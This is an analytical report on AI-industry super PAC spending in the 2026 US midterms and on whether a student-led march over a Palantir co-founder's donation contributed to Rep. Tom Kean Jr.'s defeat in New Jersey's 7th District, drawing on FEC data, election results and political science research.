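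Much of the gap exists because each network includes a nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors as a super PAC does. NOTUS (2026) noted that the $125 million Leading the Future announced for the second half of 2025 included its nonprofits. Its main super PAC reported receipts of only $50.3 million in its year-end FEC filing. The announcement may also have included money promised but not yet paid, since Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm behind half of that money, didn't pay its second $25 million until February.

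Neither FEC total is exact. The $80.8 million may be about $5 million too high, because the donors listed for Leading the Future add up to only about $76 million. The rest could be money passed between the network's committees. The $12.9 million for Public First must be too low, because the network had spent almost twice that. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that one of Public First's super PACs received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit in one quarter, and most of that seems to be missing from the tracker. If Public First raised at least what it spent, the two networks' super PACs took in a little over $100 million.

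Other counts are both above and below the organizers' number. Tech Oversight Project's *Election 2026*, a tracker run by critics of the industry, counted 17 groups that had raised more than $237 million by mid-June. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put donations from AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors at over $180 million. "More than $200 million raised" is therefore a fair summary of what the groups announced, but they spent much less on the election. The $79 million that Sataua reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026) went to 68 seats. It was about 2% of the $3.69 billion in outside spending on congressional races counted in Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*.

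### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025. It wants a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. The moratorium Kean voted for was similar but included no national rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them. Those four gave 93% of the money the network has disclosed. CNBC also lists Joe Lonsdale, another co-founder of Palantir, among the donors.

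The network has one super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. It spent half of its $37.6 million supporting Republicans, 28% supporting Democrats, and the remaining 22%, or $8.2 million, opposing a single Democrat, Alex Bores. Bores sponsored New York's AI safety law and was running for a House seat in Manhattan.

The ads often don't mention AI. For example, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes a Think Big ad that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another AI-funded ad that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

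Josh Vlasto, one of the group's leaders, argues that Congress should act while the technology is young, and that a national framework would create jobs, keep the US ahead of China and protect children. He told CNBC that the group doesn't oppose state laws as such and that it supports the final version of New York's law. But the governor had weakened the bill before signing it, and the group still spent millions to defeat Bores, who had pushed for the stronger version.

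### Public First and Anthropic

Public First exists to counter Leading the Future. It also has a super PAC for each party, and its leaders are former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Carson argues that the spending is needed to protect candidates who support AI safeguards from the other side's money, so that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

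Calling the network Anthropic's super PAC, as people often do, is only partly right. Anthropic gave the network's nonprofit $40 million in two installments and says that neither can be used to influence an election (Anthropic, 2026). It argues that AI is improving so fast that requiring companies to be open about their models is no longer enough, and that governments need the power to check safety claims and block dangerous releases. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network's super PACs with no restriction on election use, and five employees gave about $2.2 million more on the same terms.

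The ban on election use is weaker than it may seem, because an organization that gets $40 million for public education can spend its other money on elections. The nonprofit doesn't disclose its other donors. Transformer reported in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* that it asked the group in the spring how much of its funding could go to election spending and got no answer. Citation Needed says that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would help its own business.

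The students in Summit named Anthropic alongside OpenAI and Meta as companies that profit at the public's expense. Their demand made no exception for AI donors who favor regulation. That is consistent, but if all candidates met the demand, those who want strict AI laws would also lose some of their biggest donors.

### Meta and the smaller groups

Meta concentrated on the states, where legislators were writing most of the AI laws. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that Meta was funding super PACs in Texas and California, and that Meta and Google were backing another for California's legislative races. The New York Times had reported in February that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state politics, but *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, counted only $1.9 million in spending by Meta's committees through June 22.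 This state spending would not have gone toward a congressional race like Kean's.

Several smaller groups spent money on congressional races. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, funded one that favors AI regulation. Tech workers backed another, the Guardrails Alliance, which aimed to counter the billionaires' spending and had nearly $400,000 in the bank at midyear. A conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future supported Republican Senate candidates.

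### What did the money win?

By July 9, 25 of the 26 candidates that Leading the Future had backed and whose primaries were over had won. Candidates backed by Public First had won 10 of 11 primaries, and the only one to lose was Bores, whom it backed with more than $13 million.

These win rates are weak evidence of the money's power, because the groups mostly picked candidates who were going to win anyway. Think Big spent nearly $300,000 on an Oregon congresswoman who took 78% of the vote. Leading the Future copied this approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, whose spokesman boasted after the election of winning 86 of 93 races. But White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and that about half of its money had backed losing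 candidates.

The AI groups largely stayed out of competitive races in the fall. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The table shows how they did in the closer contests listed in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (Sataua and White, 2026). Some of the sums date from the primaries.

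| Race | AI group and what it spent | Result for the group |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future, $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against Buckhout | Won |
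| Florida 25th | Leading the Future, $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Won |
| Florida 25th | Public First, $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |
| Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, about $2.1 million for four Republicans | Lost all four |

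These results mostly reflect party rather than voters punishing AI money. The groups won when they backed a Democrat or opposed a Republican, and lost almost every time they backed a Republican. Other Republican spending did just as badly. According to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, only 4% of what the Congressional Leadership Fund spent in decided races went to the winning side, compared with 91% for HMP, the House Democrats' equivalent.

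The South Carolina Senate race is the best evidence of a backlash. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won in a very Republican state. But Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas, Iowa and Texas that night, so the nickname was at most part of the reason Andrews won.

### Three New Jersey congressmen

In May 2026, Think Big reported spending $661,899 in one week to help Rob Menendez, a Democrat from Jersey City, win his primary. Fox (2026), in *All of a sudden, the AI industry is spending big*, pointed out that Menendez was already the favorite. Menendez had said in March that he didn't need any outside groups, and he was running an ad that listed AI data centers first among the causes of high prices.

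The money was about 95 times the most that Thiel could legally give Kean. Think Big spent it directly on ads, so Menendez never had it and could not return it. His opponent, Mussab Ali, accused him of "inviting MAGA-aligned dark money forces to bail him out". Menendez's campaign manager replied that the congressman "has no responsibility for what an independent expenditure does". That is legally correct, but it doesn't show whether Menendez welcomed the help. Menendez, who won the primary, sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, as Kean did, and that probably explains Think Big's interest better than his views on data centers do.

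Josh Gottheimer's case is similar. Make the Road New Jersey planned its March protest against him over $13,600 in Palantir money. White's *Election results* lists $512,385 in support for him from cryptocurrency and AI super PACs, nearly 38 times as much, plus $105,100 in direct donations from the two industries. Some or all of the super PAC money may have come from crypto. Even so, the tech industry's outside support would have continued if Gottheimer had given up all the Palantir money.

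Kean doesn't fit this pattern. As of June, Citation Needed had found no spending by AI or cryptocurrency super PACs in NJ-7, in either party's primary or the general election, and no later spending has turned up. Its summary chart shows $17,700 from industry donors for Rebecca Bennett, but its list of direct contributions includes only Kean's $26,500. The two amounts differ by $8,800.

So the students' demand would have accomplished more in Summit than in Jersey City. Kean could have refused most of the AI money known to have gone directly into his race, but not whatever AI donors gave to party committees and general Republican super PACs, including most of Thiel's check to the speaker's fund.

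### How does a campaign give money back?

A campaign doesn't have to return a lawful donation. FEC rules require it to refund a donation it finds to be illegal, normally within 30 days, and give it 60 days to fix one that exceeds the limit. Thiel's $7,000 was within the limit, so Kean could choose whether to keep it.

The campaign could have written Thiel a refund check and listed it in its next FEC report. There is no deadline for a refund, and the campaign can use any of its funds, even though it has already spent the original money. Or it could have given $7,000 to a charity, which federal law allows as long as the candidate doesn't benefit personally.

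A refund returns the money to the person the protesters object to. Thiel could have given Kean's $7,000 to another Republican, though he could have afforded that donation without the refund. Politicians often give the money to charity instead to avoid this problem, sometimes choosing the charity to make a point. But the original contribution then stays in the FEC's records under the donor's name, so anyone who looks only at donations will still think the campaign kept it.

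Neither would have been a sacrifice for a campaign of that size. It had probably spent only about $800 to raise the $7,000 it would have given up.

### Palantir's money and the "Payroll"

Several Democrats had already done what the students asked of Kean. Besides Seth Moulton, they include Reps. Jason Crow of Colorado, Pat Ryan of New York and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, and Sen. John Hickenlooper of Colorado. This was a bigger change for Crow and Hickenlooper, because Palantir had its headquarters in Denver until early 2026.

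Krishnamoorthi's 2026 Senate campaign shows that refusing donations gives a candidate little control over outside spending. Cryptocurrency super PACs spent $10.3 million trying to defeat Juliana Stratton, his main rival in the Democratic primary. That spending helped Krishnamoorthi whether he wanted it or not, though Stratton still won.

Activists keep up the pressure with Purge Palantir's "Palantir Payroll" list, a useful way for people to look up their own representative. The name is misleading, though, because individual donors such as Karp and Thiel have their own political interests and may give for reasons unrelated to the company. A list of donations also can't show super PAC spending, which would matter far more in a case like Menendez's. And because the list covers members of Congress, it doesn't help voters compare an incumbent with a challenger.

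Joint fundraising makes any such count harder, because careful people could disagree about how to count a member's share of a larger check and so reach different totals.

After the election, *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times article by two writers from Make the Road Action, used the list to argue that Palantir money had become a liability. According to the article, about half of the incumbents who took money from Palantir lost, as did six of the top eight recipients of money from its executives. Susan Collins of Maine, the top recipient in Congress, was among the losers.

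These striking numbers are what one would expect even if no voter had heard of Palantir. Thiel's check went to a fund for House Republicans, many of them in close races, and those in close races were the most likely to lose in a Democratic year. Showing that the donations hurt would require comparing these members with similar Republicans in similar districts who took nothing from Palantir. The article doesn't make that comparison. It also says that Lonsdale and Brockman run Leading the Future, but they are donors.

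### Can a pledge keep super PACs out?

The No Big Tech Money pledge extends the demand from Palantir to the whole tech industry, and a group of candidates also made a pact on AI in August 2026. Anyone writing such a pledge has to decide whether it covers a Google software engineer who gives $50 or only executives and corporate PACs, and whether it covers investors such as Thiel, who no longer works at the company people associate with him. If the pledge doesn't mention joint fundraising, a candidate can keep it and still receive tech money through the party.

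No pledge, however it is worded, can keep super PAC money out of a race, because candidates can only make promises about their own campaigns. A candidate who turns down a $3,500 check from an executive can't stop that executive from giving $350,000 to a super PAC that supports the candidate. The ban on coordination would make even a private request to stay out legally awkward. A candidate can make the request in public, but the super PAC can ignore it.

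Opposing candidates can discourage outside spending if they work together. In the 2012 Senate race in Massachusetts, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren agreed that if an outside group's ad helped one of them, that candidate's campaign would donate half the ad's cost to a charity the other chose. Brown's campaign paid the penalty twice, and outside groups ran few TV or radio ads. The deal didn't cover mail or phone calls, and some of the outside money went to those instead.

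Kean could have done this only if Bennett had signed too. Each side would have had to believe it was giving up no more than the other, which is hard when one expects more outside help.

Campaign Legal Center, a nonpartisan election law group, doesn't think voluntary promises can solve the problem. It recommends more disclosure and better enforcement of the ban on coordination, but says the only full fix is to overturn the rules that allow unlimited spending. That would take a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court reversal, and a single congressman can't bring about either.

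### The case for refusing anyway

Supporters of these pledges can reply that a refusal was never meant to block super PACs. It shows voters where a candidate stands and gives them a commitment to hold the candidate to later. A member of Congress who has publicly called Palantir's money unacceptable will find it embarrassing to vote for more Palantir contracts.

Micah Lasher, who beat Bores in Manhattan, used his victory speech to tell the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", according to Fortune (2026). Neither had spent much to elect him, so he gave up nothing by saying this, and reporters covering AI policy can now quote it.

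Some evidence also suggests that public hostility can keep super PAC money out, even though a candidate's refusal can't. Leading the Future had $34 million in late October and had spent only $7.4 million on the general election. Observers told Sledge that the AI groups had realized how unpopular they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The network ended the cycle with just over $20 million unspent.

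If donors hold back because their help has become embarrassing, protests and refusals can reduce spending indirectly by adding to the embarrassment. This is plausible, but the timing suggests the Summit march and others like it played a small part at most. The AI groups' worst publicity came from the Bores race in June, and voters' anger about electric bills was growing well before August. Leading the Future may also simply be saving its money for 2028.

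Criticizing AI companies doesn't necessarily keep their money out of a candidate's race. Menendez criticized data centers in his ads and promised to take on AI companies, but their super PAC, Think Big, still spent $661,899 to help him. Either Think Big thought he didn't mean it, or it cared more about his committee seat than about what he said in his ads. Axios' *Scoop* noted that all three Democrats the group endorsed that month had called for AI regulation.

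### What do donations buy?

The strongest evidence that donors get something for their money is a 2016 experiment by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group that was asking 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. Everyone who would attend was both a constituent and a campaign donor, but the group told about a third of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were "local campaign donors" and the rest that they were "local constituents".

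When the request mentioned "donors," 12.5% of offices granted a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% of the others. The offices told about the donations were chosen at random, so the gap can't be due to donors being better connected or living in friendlier districts.

The experiment measured whether donors got access to officials, not whether officials agreed with them. Even when offices knew the requests came from donors, seven out of eight did not lead to a top-level meeting. The visitors were also ordinary local donors, whereas a company like Palantir, with lobbyists in Washington and billions in government contracts, can probably get a meeting whether or not its co-founder gave $7,000.

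It is much harder to show that donations change votes. Companies give to politicians who already agree with them, so a member who takes oil money and votes for oil might have voted the same way without it. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed nearly 40 studies of PAC contributions and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the results, the contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes against the donor's interests. The three researchers asked why companies didn't spend far more if votes could be bought so cheaply. Their review predates super PACs, so it doesn't cover whether spending $8 million against a candidate like Bores intimidates other legislators.

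In 2020, Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch compared the share prices of companies that had donated to candidates who barely won with those of companies that had donated to candidates who barely lost. If donations bought valuable favors, the first group's shares should have done better, but the researchers found no clear sign that they did.

In 1990, Richard Hall and Frank Wayman studied three House committees and found that PAC money was linked to how hard members worked on a bill, including by offering amendments, negotiating and speaking up. Donors seemed to be paying for the time of members who already sympathized with them. That kind of influence would not show up in roll-call votes, and it would be strongest in a committee, where a few members decide what a bill says. One of the three committees was Energy and Commerce, where the ban on state AI laws began 35 years later.

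## Did the march and the voter campaign contribute to Kean's defeat?

The march and the voter campaign probably made almost no difference to Kean's defeat. Rebecca Bennett beat him by 56,389 votes on November 3, 2026. Even if the organizers had talked to all 100,000 voters they promised to reach, they couldn't plausibly have changed enough votes to account for more than a fraction of that margin. No evidence has emerged that they reached that many. Republicans also lost ground all over New Jersey, including in places that had no march against Palantir.

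### The result

In the latest available tally, Bennett got 194,292 votes (57.6%), Kean got 137,903 (40.9%), and Seamus O'Toole, an independent, got the other 5,269. The New Jersey Division of Elections' *2026 Election Information and Results* (2026) shows that the state had posted its official count by December 2. That count may differ slightly from this tally, but hardly enough to matter given the gap of 16.7 percentage points.

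Kean had won by 5.4 points in 2024, so the margin moved about 22 points toward the Democrats in two years. The 2022 midterm is a better comparison for turnout, because far more people vote in presidential years. Kean received about 21,500 fewer votes than in 2022, while the Democratic total grew by about 43,600. Those totals don't show how many people switched parties and how many voted in only one of the two elections.

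The district also tends to vote against the president's party in midterms. Before the election, News 12 (2026) noted that the district's voters had ousted two incumbents in midterms over the past decade. They were Leonard Lance, a Republican who lost in 2018 during Trump's first term, and Malinowski, who lost to Kean in 2022 under President Joe Biden. Kean's defeat made 2026 the third midterm in a row in which an incumbent from the president's party lost the seat.

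### Why did reporters think he lost?

Most accounts of the defeat began with Kean's absence from the House. He stopped voting in early March and stayed away for 116 days, then said he had been hospitalized for depression. Salant counted more than 140 missed roll-call votes and wrote that the lack of a full explanation until the end became a campaign issue. CBS News' *GOP Rep. Tom Kean Jr. ousted in New Jersey reelection bid* also linked the defeat to his absence.

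According to Hayes and Yi's *Rebecca Bennett flips NJ Republican House seat for Democrats* (2026), Bennett avoided attacking Kean over his absence, though this seems to describe the campaign after he disclosed his illness. In June, before the disclosure, Rebecca Bennett for Congress' *Rebecca Bennett Wins NJ-07 Democratic Primary* (2026) mentioned his "unanswered months-long absence" alongside his stock trading.

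Reporters also pointed to Kean's support for Trump. Kean presented himself as a moderate, but Hayes and Yi cited a progressive group's scorecard that had him voting with Trump 100% of the time. Salant mentioned Kean's votes for the 2025 tax and spending law and his opposition to requiring congressional approval for the war with Iran. Some New Jersey Republicans had urged Kean to break with the president as both men fell in the polls.

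The national swing toward Democrats probably contributed most to Kean's defeat. Democrats did so well across the country that many people called it a "blue tsunami", according to WHYY's *Analysts look at Democratic victories playing out in New Jersey* (2026). They took two of New Jersey's three Republican-held House seats. Governor Sherrill, a Democrat, called the results a repudiation of everything Trump stands for.

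It is less clear who had the advantage in spending. Salant, using figures from the research group OpenSecrets, reported that the House Democrats' super PAC spent $3.1 million to help Bennett and its Republican counterpart spent $2.1 million to help Kean. VoteVets, which supports Democratic veterans, spent another $1 million on Bennett. Hayes and Yi wrote that Kean and Republican groups had $18 million for the closing weeks and outspent Democrats about 3 to 1 on broadcast and digital ads.

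Kean's own fundraising and the super PAC's $2.1 million come to only about $8.2 million, so most of the $18 million would have had to come from other groups. That total may include advertising time that Republicans booked and then canceled, since several prominent groups pulled their money from the race as his polls worsened. Either way, the figures don't suggest that Kean lost because he ran out of money. His campaign still had almost $1.4 million in the bank on October 14.

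### Was AI an issue in the race?

There is little sign that the march or the voter campaign contributed to Kean's defeat. Salant didn't mention AI, data centers or Palantir in explaining the result. Hayes and Yi report that Bennett attacked Kean over his stock trades, large corporate donations, his lack of engagement over a planned ICE detention center in the district, and his support for Trump's agenda. The first three overlap with the marchers' complaints, but none is specifically about AI.

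The overlap is weak evidence that the students influenced Bennett, because she was already using some of this material. Her campaign attacked Kean's stock trading in June, two months before the march, and news outlets had covered his trades since at least 2025.

Bennett's positive message was about other things. She built her primary campaign around her Navy service and affordability, according to WHYY's *Rebecca Bennett wins Democratic primary in New Jersey* (2026). Hayes and Yi give gas, groceries, healthcare and childcare as examples of costs, though she may well have talked about electric bills too, since they fit easily into a campaign about the cost of living. According to a September headline in the New Jersey Globe, her first general election ad was about her Navy background and ethics.

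No statement from Bennett on AI regulation or data centers has turned up, nor any promise to refuse tech donations. But she campaigned hard to overturn *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that opened the way to unlimited outside spending. Overturning it would do more about AI super PACs than the students' demand would. She was more cautious on ICE than many progressives and wanted to reform the agency rather than abolish it.

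At least one group behind the march, Make the Road Action New Jersey, had endorsed Brian Varela over Bennett in the Democratic primary. Varela, a childcare entrepreneur, came third with 19% of the vote. That may be one reason the organizers talked about exposing Kean and left Bennett out of their press release.

The few public polls don't show an effect either. In late May, Bennett led Kean 47% to 43% in a poll by Z to A Research. In mid-September, a month after the march, she led 47% to 42% in one by StimSight Research. The one-point difference in her lead could easily be chance, since the polls came from different firms and each had a margin of error of almost five points. At least one election forecaster, Inside Elections, already rated the seat as tilting toward the Democrats on June 11.

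### What became of the pledge and the $7,000?

The organizers promised to reach more than 100,000 voters in NJ-7. No count of calls, texts, leaflets or conversations has turned up from any of the three groups, so it isn't known whether they came close. They may have done a lot of work without publicizing it, as local groups often do.

The target of 100,000 people equals about 30% of everyone who voted in the race. If a volunteer has 25 conversations in an afternoon of knocking on doors, reaching that many people would take 4,000 afternoons, or 40 for each of 100 marchers, in less than 12 weeks. The target was realistic only if text messages counted.

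None of the groups is known to have claimed credit for Kean's defeat in particular. The closest any came was a post-election In These Times article by two writers from Make the Road Action, but its argument about Palantir's money concerned politicians across the country.

There is also no sign that Kean returned Thiel's $7,000 or gave it to charity. He may have thought returning it would draw more attention to the donation, or he may never have considered the request.

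### How many votes could 100,000 contacts move?

The best evidence on this comes from a 2018 analysis by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, the political scientists who also ran the experiment on donors and congressional meetings. They analyzed 49 field experiments, including nine new ones of their own, on whether campaigns change people's choice of candidate in general elections.

In a typical experiment of this kind, a campaign randomly chooses which voters on a list to contact. Researchers later ask both contacted and uncontacted voters whom they support, often in a seemingly unrelated survey. Pooling many such experiments reduces the effect of chance on the result.

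The average effect was zero. By the fall of a general election year, most voters know which party they prefer, and a canvasser rarely tells them anything that outweighs that preference.

Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions. Contact long before an election can change people's minds at first, but the effect fades before they vote, which makes a lasting effect from an August march less likely. Campaigns can also persuade voters when a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and the campaign works hard to find the voters who would care. In Oregon's 2008 Senate race, for example, groups contacted voters who supported abortion rights and wrongly believed that the Republican incumbent, Gordon Smith, did too. Some of them switched to his opponent.

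The organizers could have tried something similar with Kean's vote for the moratorium on state AI laws, by looking for Republicans and independents who wanted AI regulated and didn't know how he had voted. A $7,000 donation from a Republican billionaire to a Republican congressman is much less surprising, and the voters who would object to it were mostly going to vote for Bennett anyway.

If the campaign did much better than average, one contact in a hundred might have switched a vote from Kean to Bennett. With 100,000 contacts, that would be 1,000 switched votes. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so together they would have added 2,000 to Bennett's lead. Bennett would still have won by more than 54,000 votes without them.

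Campaigns are better at getting supporters to vote than at changing minds. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, Alan Gerber and Donald Green found that a canvasser's visit raised turnout by almost nine percentage points among people who answered the door. Later studies mostly found smaller effects. In their handbook *Get Out the Vote*, Green and Gerber estimate from many experiments that canvassers gain roughly one extra voter for every 15 people they talk to. Phone calls generally have a smaller effect, and a text message usually raises turnout by well under one percentage point.

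If every 15 conversations at the door produce one extra voter, 100,000 conversations would produce about 6,700. If four-fifths of those voters chose Bennett, her margin would grow by about 4,000. If every thousand texts produce three extra voters, 100,000 texts would produce only 300.

| What 100,000 contacts achieve | Change in Bennett's margin | Share of her 56,389-vote lead |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches (the average in the 49 experiments) | 0 | 0% |
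| Texts bring out 300 voters, all for Bennett | 300 | 0.5% |
| One person in 100 switches | 2,000 | 3.5% |
| Canvassers bring out 6,700 voters, four-fifths for Bennett | about 4,000 | 7% |
| Canvassers bring out 6,700 voters, all for Bennett | 6,700 | 12% |
| 28 people in 100 switch | about 56,000 | 99% |

The last row shows roughly what it would have taken to decide the election. The campaign would have had to reach all 100,000 people and persuade more than a quarter of them to change sides, and no campaign persuades that large a share of the people it contacts.

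The smaller effects would matter in a closer race. Malinowski beat Kean by about 5,300 votes in 2020 and lost to him by fewer than 9,000 in 2022. A good canvassing operation of the promised size could have come close to deciding the 2020 election. The pledge was therefore a reasonable goal in a swing district, even though the 2026 race was not close.

### Did Kean do worse than other Republicans?

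NJ-7 moved toward the Democrats about as much as the rest of the state did. If the march and the voter campaign had hurt Kean badly, the district should have moved further than places without such a campaign.

| District | 2024 margin | 2026 margin | Shift toward Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | D +17.8 | D +41.2 | 23.4 points |
| 2nd | R +16.9 | D +3.3 | 20.2 points |
| **7th (Kean)** | **R +5.4** | **D +16.7** | **22.1 points** |
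| 9th | D +4.9 | D +35.6 | 30.7 points |
| 10th | D +52.2 | D +69.5 | 17.3 points |

The statewide shift in House races was about 21.5 points, slightly exaggerated because no Republican ran in the 8th District. The 2nd District, in southern New Jersey, is the most useful comparison because it also had a Republican incumbent, Jeff Van Drew, who lost. There was no known march or voter campaign of this kind against him. NJ-7 shifted only 1.9 points more than the 2nd, or about 6,400 votes. That difference also includes any effects of Kean's absence, his stock trades and any advantage Bennett had as a candidate, so the march can account for little of it.

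The comparison would miss any effect that was the same everywhere, such as general anger about data centers and Big Tech. The 2nd District includes Vineland, which had its own fight over a data center, so both incumbents may have lost some votes over the issue. But a march of about 100 people in Summit can't have done much to cause anger in Vineland.

In NJ-7, Kean did slightly worse than Justin Murphy, the Republican Senate candidate on the same ballot. Murphy, a former deputy mayor of a small town, was much less famous than Kean, and the marchers had never mentioned him. He lost the district to Democratic Senator Cory Booker by about 15 points, while Kean lost it to Bennett by 16.7.

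Two years earlier, Kean had run more than three points ahead of his party's Senate candidate in the district. This time he ran behind Murphy, a relative drop of about five points, or some 17,000 votes. The estimate is rough because different people ran for the Senate in the two years and Booker had strengths of his own. But it gives an idea of how much Kean's particular problems hurt him, and the absence and the stock trades probably account for most of that. If he had won back all 17,000 votes of that margin, he would still have lost by about 39,000.
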